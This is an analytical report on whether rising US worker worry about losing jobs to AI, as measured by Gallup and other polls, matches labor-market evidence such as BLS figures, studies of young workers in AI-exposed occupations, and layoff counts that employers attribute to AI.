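How much the sample's party mix matters depends on how far the parties disagree. When Gallup asked in April 2026 whether people's finances were getting worse, 75% of Democrats said yes, compared with 26% of Republicans. Moving 5% of the sample from one party to the other would change that result by about 2.5 points. On the obsolescence question, the parties were equally worried in 2023 and independents were only three points higher, so moving 10% of the sample from independents to the parties would change the total by 0.3 points. The parties may have diverged since then, but even if they were now 15 points apart, moving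 5% of the sample between them would change the result by less than one point.

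## What other polls find

Chance could just about explain Gallup's one-year rise from 20% to 27% if the August poll were the only evidence. Other pollsters have asked different samples of workers similar questions, which provides a separate check. Several have also asked about jobs nationwide, and the answers were much more pessimistic.

### Polls about the respondent's own job

In Gallup's workforce survey, the share of employees who thought they were likely to lose their job to technology within five years rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in February 2026. If Gallup surveyed about as many people in both years, chance could explain a change of only about 1.3 points, so the increase is almost certainly real.

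Most of the 18% were not very sure they would lose their jobs. Makridis found that in most survey waves since 2023, only 3% to 4% of workers thought this was very likely. Half of employees in 2025 answered "not at all likely", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Among employees whose organization had adopted AI, 23% expected to lose their job. Kemp reported that 41% of employees worked in such organizations, which implies that about 15% of other employees expected the same. Employees of AI-adopting organizations were also more likely to report that their employer was letting people go (23%, compared with 16% elsewhere) and that it was hiring (34%, compared with 28%).

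*More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the share of employees in organizations that had adopted AI reached 47% by the second quarter of 2026. If expectations of job loss stayed the same among workers in adopting organizations and among those in other organizations, this increase alone would add about half a percentage point to the 18%. Semafor's story was about AI use, not job loss, so February's figure for job loss appears to be the latest.

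The closest match to Gallup's obsolescence question comes from Quinnipiac University, which also polls by calling randomly dialed phone numbers. In March 2026, it asked 800 employed adults how concerned they were that AI "may make your job obsolete". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 10% were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned. Gallup's 27% is within the 4.3-point margin of error for the combined 30%. Unlike Gallup, Quinnipiac asked about AI instead of technology in general and set no time limit.

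Fox News polled registered voters in the same week. It found that 31% of those with jobs were concerned about losing them to AI in the next five years and 69% were not.

Two other polls produced much higher figures. HarrisX surveyed workers earning under $50,000 a year for Merit America, a nonprofit that trains low-wage workers for better-paid careers. In that poll, 49% thought they could lose their jobs to AI, according to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026). The highest figure comes from ETS's *U.S. Workers Know They Must Adapt but Action Is Stalling* (2026), which found that 58% of US workers feared becoming obsolete.

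A survey by the polling company YouGov measured job losses that workers had experienced rather than ones they feared. About 3% of workers said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the survey and described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

| Poll | What workers judged | Period | Answers counted | Sample | Sponsor | Result |
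|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July–August 2026 | Whether they had lost a job due to AI | Since 2023 | Yes | 1,250 employed adults from an opt-in online panel | Jeffrey Dixon | 3% |
| Gallup workforce survey, February 2026 | How likely technology is to eliminate their job | Five years | Very or somewhat likely | 23,717 employees from a randomly recruited panel | Gallup | 18% |
| Gallup Work and Education poll, August 2026 | Worry about their job becoming obsolete | The near future | Worried | 507 workers, by telephone | Gallup | 27% |
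| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Concern that AI may make their job obsolete | None | Very or somewhat concerned | 800 workers, by telephone | Quinnipiac University | 30% |
| Fox News, March 2026 | Concern that AI could eliminate their job | Five years | Extremely or very concerned | Employed people among 1,001 registered voters, by telephone and online | Fox News | 31% |
| HarrisX, January 2026 | Whether they could lose their job to AI | – | Think they could | Workers earning under $50,000 | Merit America | 49% |
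| ETS, August–September 2025 | Anxiety about becoming obsolete in their field | None | Agree | Workers among 15,357 adults, online | ETS | 58% |

### Why the figures range from 18% to 58%

ETS published its US results in July 2026, but the Harris Poll did the interviews between August 25 and September 10, 2025, just after Gallup finished its 2025 Work and Education poll on August 20. ETS's 58% is therefore comparable to Gallup's 20% from 2025, not its 27% from 2026. Fear of obsolescence can't have nearly tripled in a few weeks, so almost all of the difference must come from what the pollsters asked and whom.

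The wording probably matters most. The statement in ETS's *2026 Human Progress Report* (2026) is "I experience anxiety about becoming obsolete in my field". It doesn't mention technology, a time limit or the loss of a job. An accountant who feels out of date next to younger colleagues could agree with it and still feel sure of keeping the job. Many respondents may have meant something similar, since 45% of US workers in the same survey worried about competing with younger or more tech-savvy workers, according to ETS's *2026 Human Progress Report 50 States Edition* (2026).

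ETS also reported that 56% of US workers worried that their current job could be disrupted. Its global report's examples of disruption include new skill requirements as well as obsolescence, so someone who expected only to need new skills could have agreed.

People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read or show to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In ETS's US survey, 78% of workers agreed that job security no longer exists without continuous adaptation, and 85% agreed that learning new skills is a necessity. Alaskans were the most likely in the country to agree with several quite different statements, including the one about job security (92%), that their degree did not match employers' needs (91% of working graduates) and that exams should test practical skills (97%). ETS promised only 300 respondents per state, so a few dozen people who agreed with everything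 could have produced this pattern.

The word "could" explains much of the HarrisX result. A worker who puts the risk at one in ten can truthfully say it could happen, but would probably not call it likely. Low pay may explain less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of workers with household incomes below $50,000 were concerned about their own job, the same share as among all workers. But HarrisX and Quinnipiac defined low income differently, and in Gallup's 2023 poll low-income workers were clearly more worried than others.

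The polls also offered different answers. Quinnipiac included "somewhat concerned", which two thirds of its concerned workers chose. Fox News offered only "extremely", "very", "not very" and "not at all" concerned, so mildly worried people had to overstate or understate their concern. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that in the November 2025 version of the Fox poll, 12% of employed voters were extremely concerned and 29% were not concerned at all. About 30% were concerned in total, which leaves roughly 40% who were "not very concerned". Some of them would presumably have chosen "somewhat", so the near-perfect agreement between Fox and Quinnipiac is partly luck.

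Balara's breakdown by group is not reliable enough to use, because its figures do not fit with an overall share of 30%. Concern is between 14% and 24% in the five industries listed, and no more than 26% in the groups most likely to be concerned.

Gallup's 18% is the lowest of the figures about the future, probably because its workforce survey asks what workers expect to happen rather than what worries them. The survey is mostly online, like the ETS one, so the online format alone does not raise the figures.

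Asking workers whether their jobs are safe, rather than whether they fear losing them, can change how worried they appear. ADP Research, part of a payroll company, found that 22% of workers worldwide strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination. Benefits and Pensions Monitor reported this under the headline *Only one in five workers feel their job is safe*, which suggests that four in five feel unsafe, but the 22% excludes anyone who agreed less strongly.

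The sponsors of the two highest figures both have an interest in the subject. ETS sells tests and credentials, and in its press release it urges governments and employers to pay for more of them. Merit America trains workers for new careers. These interests may explain why both sponsors chose broad questions and emphasized the largest numbers to journalists, though they don't make the data false. Gallup also has a commercial interest, since it sells workplace advice to employers.

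YouGov's 3% is much lower than the rest because it covers only losses that have already happened. It represents about 38 people, and if one respondent in a hundred had ticked "yes" by mistake, a third of the reported losses would be errors. YouGov also surveyed only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost work to AI and not found more. Another 3% to 4% were unsure, and Dixon points out that workers often can't know whether AI was to blame.

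More workers in Dixon's survey reported gains from AI than losses. About 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion that they linked to it. YouGov was finishing the survey's interviews as Gallup began its August 2026 poll. The share of workers in Gallup's poll who worried about becoming obsolete was roughly nine times the share in Dixon's survey who said they had already lost a job to AI.

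### Polls about the country's jobs

News stories sometimes blur the difference between fear for one's own job and fear for other people's. The Center Square's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* describes registered voters as concerned about AI "replacing their jobs". That would be more than double the share in the Fox poll, and many registered voters are retired. The story's chart is titled "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers", which suggests that respondents were thinking about workers in general.

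Polls that clearly ask about the whole country find that most respondents expect job losses. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on its standing panel, and 71% thought AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to the annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years.

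Quinnipiac and Fox asked about the country in the same March polls in which they asked workers about their own jobs.

| Poll | Period | Expect fewer jobs | Previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 | Ten years | 79% | 73% (2025) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 20 years | 71% | 64% (2024) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | None | 70% | 56% (April 2025) |
| Fox News, March 2026 | Five years | 59% | 58% (November 2025) |

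The Fox figure is probably lower because about a third of voters said it was too soon to tell, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it*. Only 7% thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, so nearly nine in ten of the voters who took a side expected a net loss of jobs. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 14% did.

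The time frame a poll asks about seems to affect answers less than one might expect. More people predicted job losses over ten years in the Bentley-Gallup survey than over 20 years in Pew's, although anyone who expects a lasting loss within ten years should also expect it within 20. Differences in wording, answer choices and samples must account for the gap.

Young adults' views have changed the most. These are Pew's figures for each age group:

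| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 used to be more hopeful than middle-aged people but now hold much the same view. The Bentley-Gallup survey shows the same change in a single year. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Pessimism also grew among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%.

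Some people think AI is already hurting the job market. In a later Fox poll, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

Another widely reported figure measures unease about the job market, with AI as one possible cause. In October 2026, Axios published a chart showing that 48% of adults were very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs. The data came from a Pew survey of 5,062 adults (Brown and Rothschild, 2026, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*). Brown and Rothschild link the result to fear of AI, and half of the respondents did say they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. But someone could worry about job seekers because of high interest rates or slow hiring, without thinking about AI.

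### Why people expect national losses but feel safer themselves

About 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while about 30% of workers fear for their own. One possible reason for this gap is that the questions cover different periods. A worker might expect AI to eliminate many jobs by 2046 and still feel safe for the next few years. The period affected workers' answers about their own jobs in May 2017, when Gallup found that twice as many expected technology to eliminate their job within 20 years as within five.

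The gap between expecting job losses overall and worrying about one's own job remains when both questions cover the same period. Fox asked about the next five years in both questions and found 59% expecting a net loss of jobs and 31% concerned about their own. Quinnipiac set no period for either question and found 70% and 30%, respectively. Different time spans can explain part of the difference between Pew's 71% and Gallup's 27%, but most of it must have another cause.

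The national polls include people without jobs, but that doesn't explain the gap either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, almost the same as the 70% among all adults. In Pew's survey, people aged 65 and over, most of whom are retired, were the most optimistic group. Removing them would raise the national figure and widen the gap.

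In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of white-collar workers expected fewer opportunities nationally and 32% were concerned about their own job, so at least 39% expected a national decline without being concerned for themselves. Among blue-collar workers, the figures were 73% and 22%, so at least 51% held both views.

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she called this combination of worry about the job market and confidence in one's own prospects the "Workforce Paradox". Psychologists have found a similar tendency, called optimism bias, in many areas of life. For example, people rate their own risk of illness or accidents as lower than average.

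Optimism bias may well play a part, but workers don't all feel equally safe. White-collar and blue-collar workers had almost the same expectations for the country, yet white-collar workers were ten percentage points more likely to be concerned about their own jobs. That difference makes sense if workers were thinking of chatbots, which can draft a contract but can't repair a roof. It suggests that at least some of them had considered what their jobs involve.

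Both beliefs could also be correct. If AI eliminated five of every hundred jobs over the next ten years and created none, workers would be right to tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs, and 95 out of 100 would also be right to think that their own will survive. The national questions cover only whether the number of jobs will fall, so a person who expects a loss of 1% gives the same answer as one who expects a loss of 50%.

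The number of jobs can also shrink without anyone being dismissed, if employers stop replacing people who leave. That hurts people looking for work, and Quinnipiac's phrase "job opportunities" fits their situation well. Among Generation Z, which Quinnipiac defines as adults born in 1997 or later, 81% expected opportunities to decrease, but only 26% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own obsolete. Fear that employers will stop hiring would explain both answers. Brown and Rothschild also cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which respondents put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at just 46% on average.

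To show whether workers underestimate their own risk, a poll would have to ask each of them what percentage of existing jobs AI will eliminate in the next five years and how likely their own job is to be one of them. None of the polls described here asked both questions. In a representative sample, the average answers should be roughly equal. If workers expected 20% of jobs to disappear but put their own risk at 8% on average, they would be either underestimating the risk to their own jobs or overestimating the risk to other people's.

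Workers' expectations about their own jobs are not especially reassuring. If only half of the 18% who think they are likely to lose their job within five years are right, 9% of workers will lose their jobs to technology in that time.

### Which polls support Gallup's rise

A poll can test the rise in worry only if the pollster asked workers about their own jobs at least twice, with the same wording, and far enough apart. Quinnipiac's comes closest. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists three readings, which follow the same path as Gallup's:

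| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% (May) | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |
| Gallup: worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 22% (August) | 20% (August) | 27% (August) |

Quinnipiac interviewed 867 workers in 2025 and 800 in 2026. The 2026 margin of 4.3 points implies a design effect of about 1.5. Using that value for both years, the standard error of the difference is

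$$\sqrt{1.5\left[\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{867} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{800}\right]} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. The nine-point rise therefore has a 95% interval of about four to 14 points and a z-score of about 3.4. If concern had not changed, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. This is much stronger evidence than Gallup's own one-year comparison, which has a z-score of 1.9, and it comes from a separate organization with a separate sample.

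The Gallup workforce survey also supports the finding that worry rose, but it measures expectation, so it can't confirm by how much. The figures in both that survey and the Quinnipiac poll had risen by March 2026, which suggests that much of the increase Gallup reported in September had happened by the spring.

Like Gallup's figure, Quinnipiac's dipped slightly in 2025. So did the share of adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey who expected fewer jobs, which went from 75% to 73% before rising to 79%. Each dip is small enough to be noise, but the three together make it more plausible that Americans really were a little less worried about AI and jobs that year.

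The Fox poll found the same level of concern in March 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't rule out a rise. The two polls were only four months apart, and concern could have increased before November, after March or both. Fox doesn't give the number of employed voters, but if there were about 600 in each poll, the polls could easily have missed a change of five points.

The other polls about workers' own jobs can't confirm or contradict the rise Gallup found. HarrisX and YouGov each have only one reading, and YouGov asked about the past. ETS did its US interviews before the rise. Its global figure for anxiety about obsolescence fell from 60% to 58% in a year, but that figure covers 18 countries and also ends in 2025.

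The national polls support Gallup's finding only indirectly. The Pew, Bentley-Gallup and Quinnipiac polls all show more people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs, which is consistent with a rise in personal worry. But people can become more pessimistic about jobs nationally without becoming more afraid of losing their own.

Concern about finding work can rise without more workers worrying that their jobs will become obsolete. The share of people who told Pew they were very concerned about people struggling to find work rose from 27% in April 2023 to 42% in September 2025, while Gallup's figure for worry about obsolescence went from 22% to 20%. Between September 2025 and July 2026, Gallup's figure rose seven points, but Pew's rose only from 42% to 44%. A general loss of confidence in the job market is therefore a poor explanation for Gallup's rise.

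Quinnipiac's results for particular groups of workers partly match Gallup's. Quinnipiac found that 30% of workers were concerned, whether or not they had a four-year degree, which fits Gallup's finding that the education gap has almost closed. But it found that 39% of women were concerned, compared with 23% of men, whereas Gallup's most recent breakdown by sex, from 2023, showed almost no difference.

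Gallup's 15-point age gap does not appear in Quinnipiac's results. Quinnipiac found concern among 26% of Generation Z workers, 34% of millennials, 25% of Generation X and 35% of baby boomers. These groups are small, and boomers who still work are not typical of their generation. Even so, the evidence that younger workers are much more afraid for their own jobs comes mainly from Gallup.

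## What employment data show

When Gallup published the 27% figure, Saad added that workers' worry appeared to be outpacing actual displacement by AI. The evidence was solid hiring, a steady 4.1% unemployment rate and data showing a modest overall effect of AI on employment. No official statistic counts the US jobs lost to AI, so anyone testing the claim has to use indirect evidence: general labor-market figures, comparisons between workers more and less exposed to AI, and employers' stated reasons for layoffs.

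### The labor market in late 2026

Layoffs and unemployment have both fallen over the past year. We would expect both to rise if AI were putting large numbers of people out of work. The figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026), EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) and Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). Some year-earlier figures were calculated by subtracting the changes these sources reported.

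| Measure | Latest (2026) | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% (November) | 4.5% |
| Unemployed people | 6.9 million (November) | 7.8 million |
| Unemployed for less than five weeks | 1.9 million (November) | 2.5 million |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.6 million (October) | 1.9 million |
| Workers quitting | 3.3 million (October) | 3.0 million |
| Hires | 5.4 million (October) | – |
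| Job openings | 7.7 million (October) | 7.2 million |
| Median time unemployed so far | 12.2 weeks (November) | – |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for 27 weeks or more | 28% (November) | – |

The number of jobs looks worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions lowered the combined September and October figures by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Berger treats this as ordinary monthly noise. Employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 through October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024, as Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reported.

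Low unemployment is weaker evidence against displacement than it used to be. Immigration has dropped and baby boomers are retiring, so fewer people are competing for work, and some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. If AI were also reducing demand for workers, the smaller supply of workers could partly offset the effect on unemployment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise a similar possibility, that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

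Data for individual industries are mixed. In October, the layoff rate in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, reached 2.7%, its highest on record outside the start of the pandemic, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). But finance and professional services, which Irwin (2026) describes as vulnerable to AI in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, led that month's increase in job openings. Both findings are weak evidence of a trend unless several more months of data confirm them.

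### Few layoffs, long searches

Economists call the US job market "low-hire, low-fire". People with jobs are fairly secure, but people who are unemployed or looking for their first job can struggle (Los Angeles Times, *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish*, 2026). In October, the 5.4 million hires equalled 3.4% of all jobs, and the 1.6 million layoffs equalled about 1%. LinkedIn's hiring rate is still 20% below its pre-pandemic level (Marketplace, *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling*, 2026).

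In such a market, workers can have more to fear even when employers lay off fewer people. Suppose a worker has a 5% chance of losing a job this year and would need 10 weeks to find another. The average loss is 0.5 weeks of work. If the chance falls to 4% but the search takes 20 weeks, the average loss rises to 0.8 weeks.

The official duration figures overstate how much job searches have lengthened. Berger notes that unemployment has fallen over the past year almost entirely among people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less, while the number out of work for longer has hardly changed. With fewer short spells in the count, the median rises even if nobody is searching for longer. If 1.9 million people were long-term unemployed a year ago, as they are now, their share of the unemployed rose from 24% to 28% only because the total shrank.

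Katarína Borovičková and Claudia Macaluso, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found in August 2026 that long-term unemployment had risen mainly because unemployed people were finding jobs at a lower rate, rather than because layoffs had increased. IBTimes UK's *'Low-Hire, Low-Fire'* (2026) describes their study and gives a mean duration of unemployment of 27.1 weeks for October. The median that month was 11.9 weeks, so a minority of very long searches must be raising the mean.

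Slow hiring may help explain why worry is high, but it doesn't easily explain why worry rose between August 2025 and August 2026, because hiring improved over that period. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, now calls the market "medium hire, low fire".

### Studies of the whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing many clerks or programmers, their occupations would shrink relative to others and the mix would change unusually fast. The lab's researchers found a mostly stable labor market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, they wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. In early 2026 they called anxiety about AI's effect on the current labor market "largely speculative", Fortune (2026) reported. An October 14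 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The occupational mix is good for detecting mass layoffs in particular occupations, but it can miss smaller changes. If law firms keep their experienced paralegals and stop hiring new ones, the share of workers who are paralegals will barely change for years.

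Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had better information about who was using AI. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots did no worse than similar workers who did not, and the estimates ruled out average effects of more than about 2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. However, the Danish surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used AI to help with single tasks. They also covered only people who already had jobs, so they reveal little about applicants who were never hired.

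*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring their exposure to AI with records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment in highly exposed occupations after 2023, relative to other occupations. But only 11 of the occupations counted as highly exposed, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). With so few, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

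The same problem affects their more striking result, that real wage growth slowed by 6.7 percentage points in the exposed occupations. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute said the sample was too small to be convincing. By contrast, advertised pay in AI-exposed jobs on the job site Indeed has carried a premium of 5.7% since ChatGPT's release, or 2.4% after researchers compared the same job titles over time and allowed for seniority, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026).

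The newest evidence is less reassuring. Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026) quotes an analysis from the start of December 2026 by Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs. They found that parts of the economy with higher AI adoption now have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and that both relationships are statistically significant. Employment had suffered in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology occupations, while data centers had increased demand for construction workers. These correlations can't establish that AI is the cause, because some of the earliest adopters, such as technology companies, hired unusually fast after the pandemic and may have been shrinking anyway.

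### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover about one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records to track monthly employment in occupations with different levels of AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the more exposed occupations was stable.

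The gap has since widened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), an August summary of their revised paper, put the shortfall at 19% as of June, up from 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) compared the 19% with the 13% in the paper's first version, which is not a like-for-like comparison and makes the increase look larger.

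The Indian Express' headline also misdescribes the 19%, which is a gap between two groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five levels of exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the top two levels and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the top two levels therefore had about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 in the other three. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other three levels.

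Employers seem to have produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Employment fell where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI more often helped workers do their tasks. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This fits the idea that AI substitutes best for what a new graduate knows, although the researchers describe all of these findings as patterns, not as proof that AI caused the changes.

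The researchers also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they have become more sensitive to the exact method. The 19% may therefore overstate the effect on young workers nationally.

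Other data sources, with different weaknesses, also suggest that early-career workers are faring worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates in the most AI-exposed majors had initial employment declines of five percentage points and earnings declines of 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used job postings to identify firms that had adopted AI and found that these firms cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023, according to a summary in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). That result may partly reflect other differences between firms that adopt AI early and those that don't.

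### Why total employment barely moves

Young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Suppose that 8 of every 100 workers are aged 22 to 25, and that 3 of those 8 work in highly exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those three removes about 0.3 jobs per 100 workers, or roughly half a million jobs nationally, over three and a half years. If employment among the other five grows by 10%, that adds 0.5 jobs per 100 workers, so total employment of young workers rises slightly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) similarly attributes the small overall change to the lack of disruption among older workers and in less exposed occupations.

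A hiring slowdown is also harder to see in employment data than layoffs are. People a company never hired don't appear in its layoff figures. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, and one who goes back to university is not in the labor force. Lisa Countryman-Quiroz, who runs a job-training nonprofit in California, told Marketplace that more than 40% of college graduates trying to start a career were in jobs that didn't match what they had studied.

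The Yale and Stanford results can therefore both be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list six findings, the first of which is that there is no economy-wide displacement.

### Interest rates and other explanations

Job openings peaked at 12.3 million in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and fell steadily as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies that aren't expanding need fewer beginners. Iscenko and Millet (2026) challenged the Stanford study, and Fortune reported that economists at Google attributed its results to interest rates. Other critics have blamed overhiring by technology companies, remote work and lingering disruption from the pandemic.

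*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) supports the critics on timing. It uses monthly counts of people claiming unemployment benefits, grouped by their previous occupation. But the data have a serious gap, because California, the center of the US technology industry, reported no continuing claimants in computer and mathematical occupations for 48 of the 70 months studied. New graduates also rarely qualify for unemployment benefits, so the counts are better suited to studying experienced workers than the group the Stanford researchers are worried about.

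Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They accepted that interest rates affect overall employment but saw little evidence that rates explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In the August revision, the gap remained after they allowed for occupations' exposure to interest rates and remote work, and after they excluded technology firms. It also kept widening well after rates had peaked. Young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the end of a temporary pandemic boom does not fully explain the later decline.

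Interest rates probably explain much of the general slump in hiring since 2022. They are a weaker explanation for why employment of young people fell in occupations exposed to AI while it grew by 10% in the rest. Education is harder to rule out, because the gap shrinks when researchers adjust for it. Perhaps employers have become less interested in hiring graduates for office jobs. But if AI caused this, adjusting for education would also remove part of AI's effect.

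### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 116,175 announced cuts from January to August 2026, about 22% of the total, Business Today reported. They cited it for 54,836 in all of 2025. AI was the most common reason for the year through August but ranked fourth in August itself, with 3,462 cuts.

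Monthly job cuts attributed to AI roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the share of workers worried about obsolescence grew by about a third. By this measure, displacement has been growing faster than worry. Saad's statement holds only if "outpacing" refers to the levels of worry and displacement rather than their growth. The 116,175 cuts attributed to AI amount to fewer than one job in a thousand, and about 1% of the roughly 13 million layoffs employers would make in eight months at October's rate.

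These counts can overstate AI's role. A company may carry out an announced cut slowly, partly by not replacing people who leave, or not at all. Meta planned to reorganize around smaller teams supported by AI, then scaled back parts of the plan after concerns about productivity, reliability and security. A company may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". Investors may prefer news of new technology to news of falling sales or past overhiring. When the payments company Block announced in February that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams to do more. Outsiders can't easily check how many of those jobs AI could do.

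Employers can also understate AI's role. Blaming AI may anger the remaining staff or attract politicians' attention, so "restructuring" is a safer word. Fortune noted that Amazon attributed a round of mass cuts to reducing bureaucracy, although it was investing heavily in AI. A manager may not know whether a team of eight can do the work of ten because of AI or because of better organization. The count also leaves out jobs that employers stop filling, which the Stanford data suggest account for most of the effect.

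Because some errors raise the count and others lower it, the true number could be well above or below 116,175. It would have to be many times higher to approach the number of workers who worry about losing their jobs to technology. Challenger's counts are also far below the number implied by YouGov's survey, in which 3% of workers said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023.

### Whether the most worried groups are losing the most

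Younger workers worry more in Gallup's poll and have fared worse in the employment data, but the age groups are very different. Gallup's younger group runs from 18 to 44, while the Stanford study found a shortfall only among people aged 22 to 25 in certain occupations. Most workers in Gallup's group are old enough to count as experienced, and experienced workers have shown no comparable gap. Those in their thirties and early forties who worry may expect the problem to reach them later, and with 20 or 30 years of work ahead, they have more reason than a 60-year-old to consider that.

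Gallup's figure covers only people with jobs, so it also leaves out some of the young people whom AI may have harmed most. A 23-year-old working in an occupation exposed to AI has already got through the hardest stage, which is finding a job.

The data are less clear on education. Graduates and non-graduates now worry at similar rates. The Census results show harm among new graduates in exposed majors, which fits the rise in graduates' worry since 2021. But the Stanford researchers found smaller gaps between exposed and less exposed young workers in occupations with a higher share of graduates, The Indian Express reported. Graduates are more likely to do exposed work, but a degree may offer some protection within it. Non-graduates' worry may also be justified, because customer service, one of the occupations where Goldman's economists see weaker employment, employs many people without degrees.

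Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that women are more exposed to AI on average. This matches the higher concern among women in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, but the researchers have so far said only that they will monitor the difference.

### Whether workers' forecasts come true

Several economists have compared workers' estimates of their risk of losing their job with what later happened to them. In *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, Stephens (2004) used the Health and Retirement Study, which repeatedly interviews Americans over 50, and found that workers who gave themselves a higher chance of losing their job lost it more often. In *Fears and Realisations of Employment Insecurity*, Dickerson and Green (2012) found that workers' fears also helped predict job loss in Germany and Australia, although workers tended to overestimate the risk.

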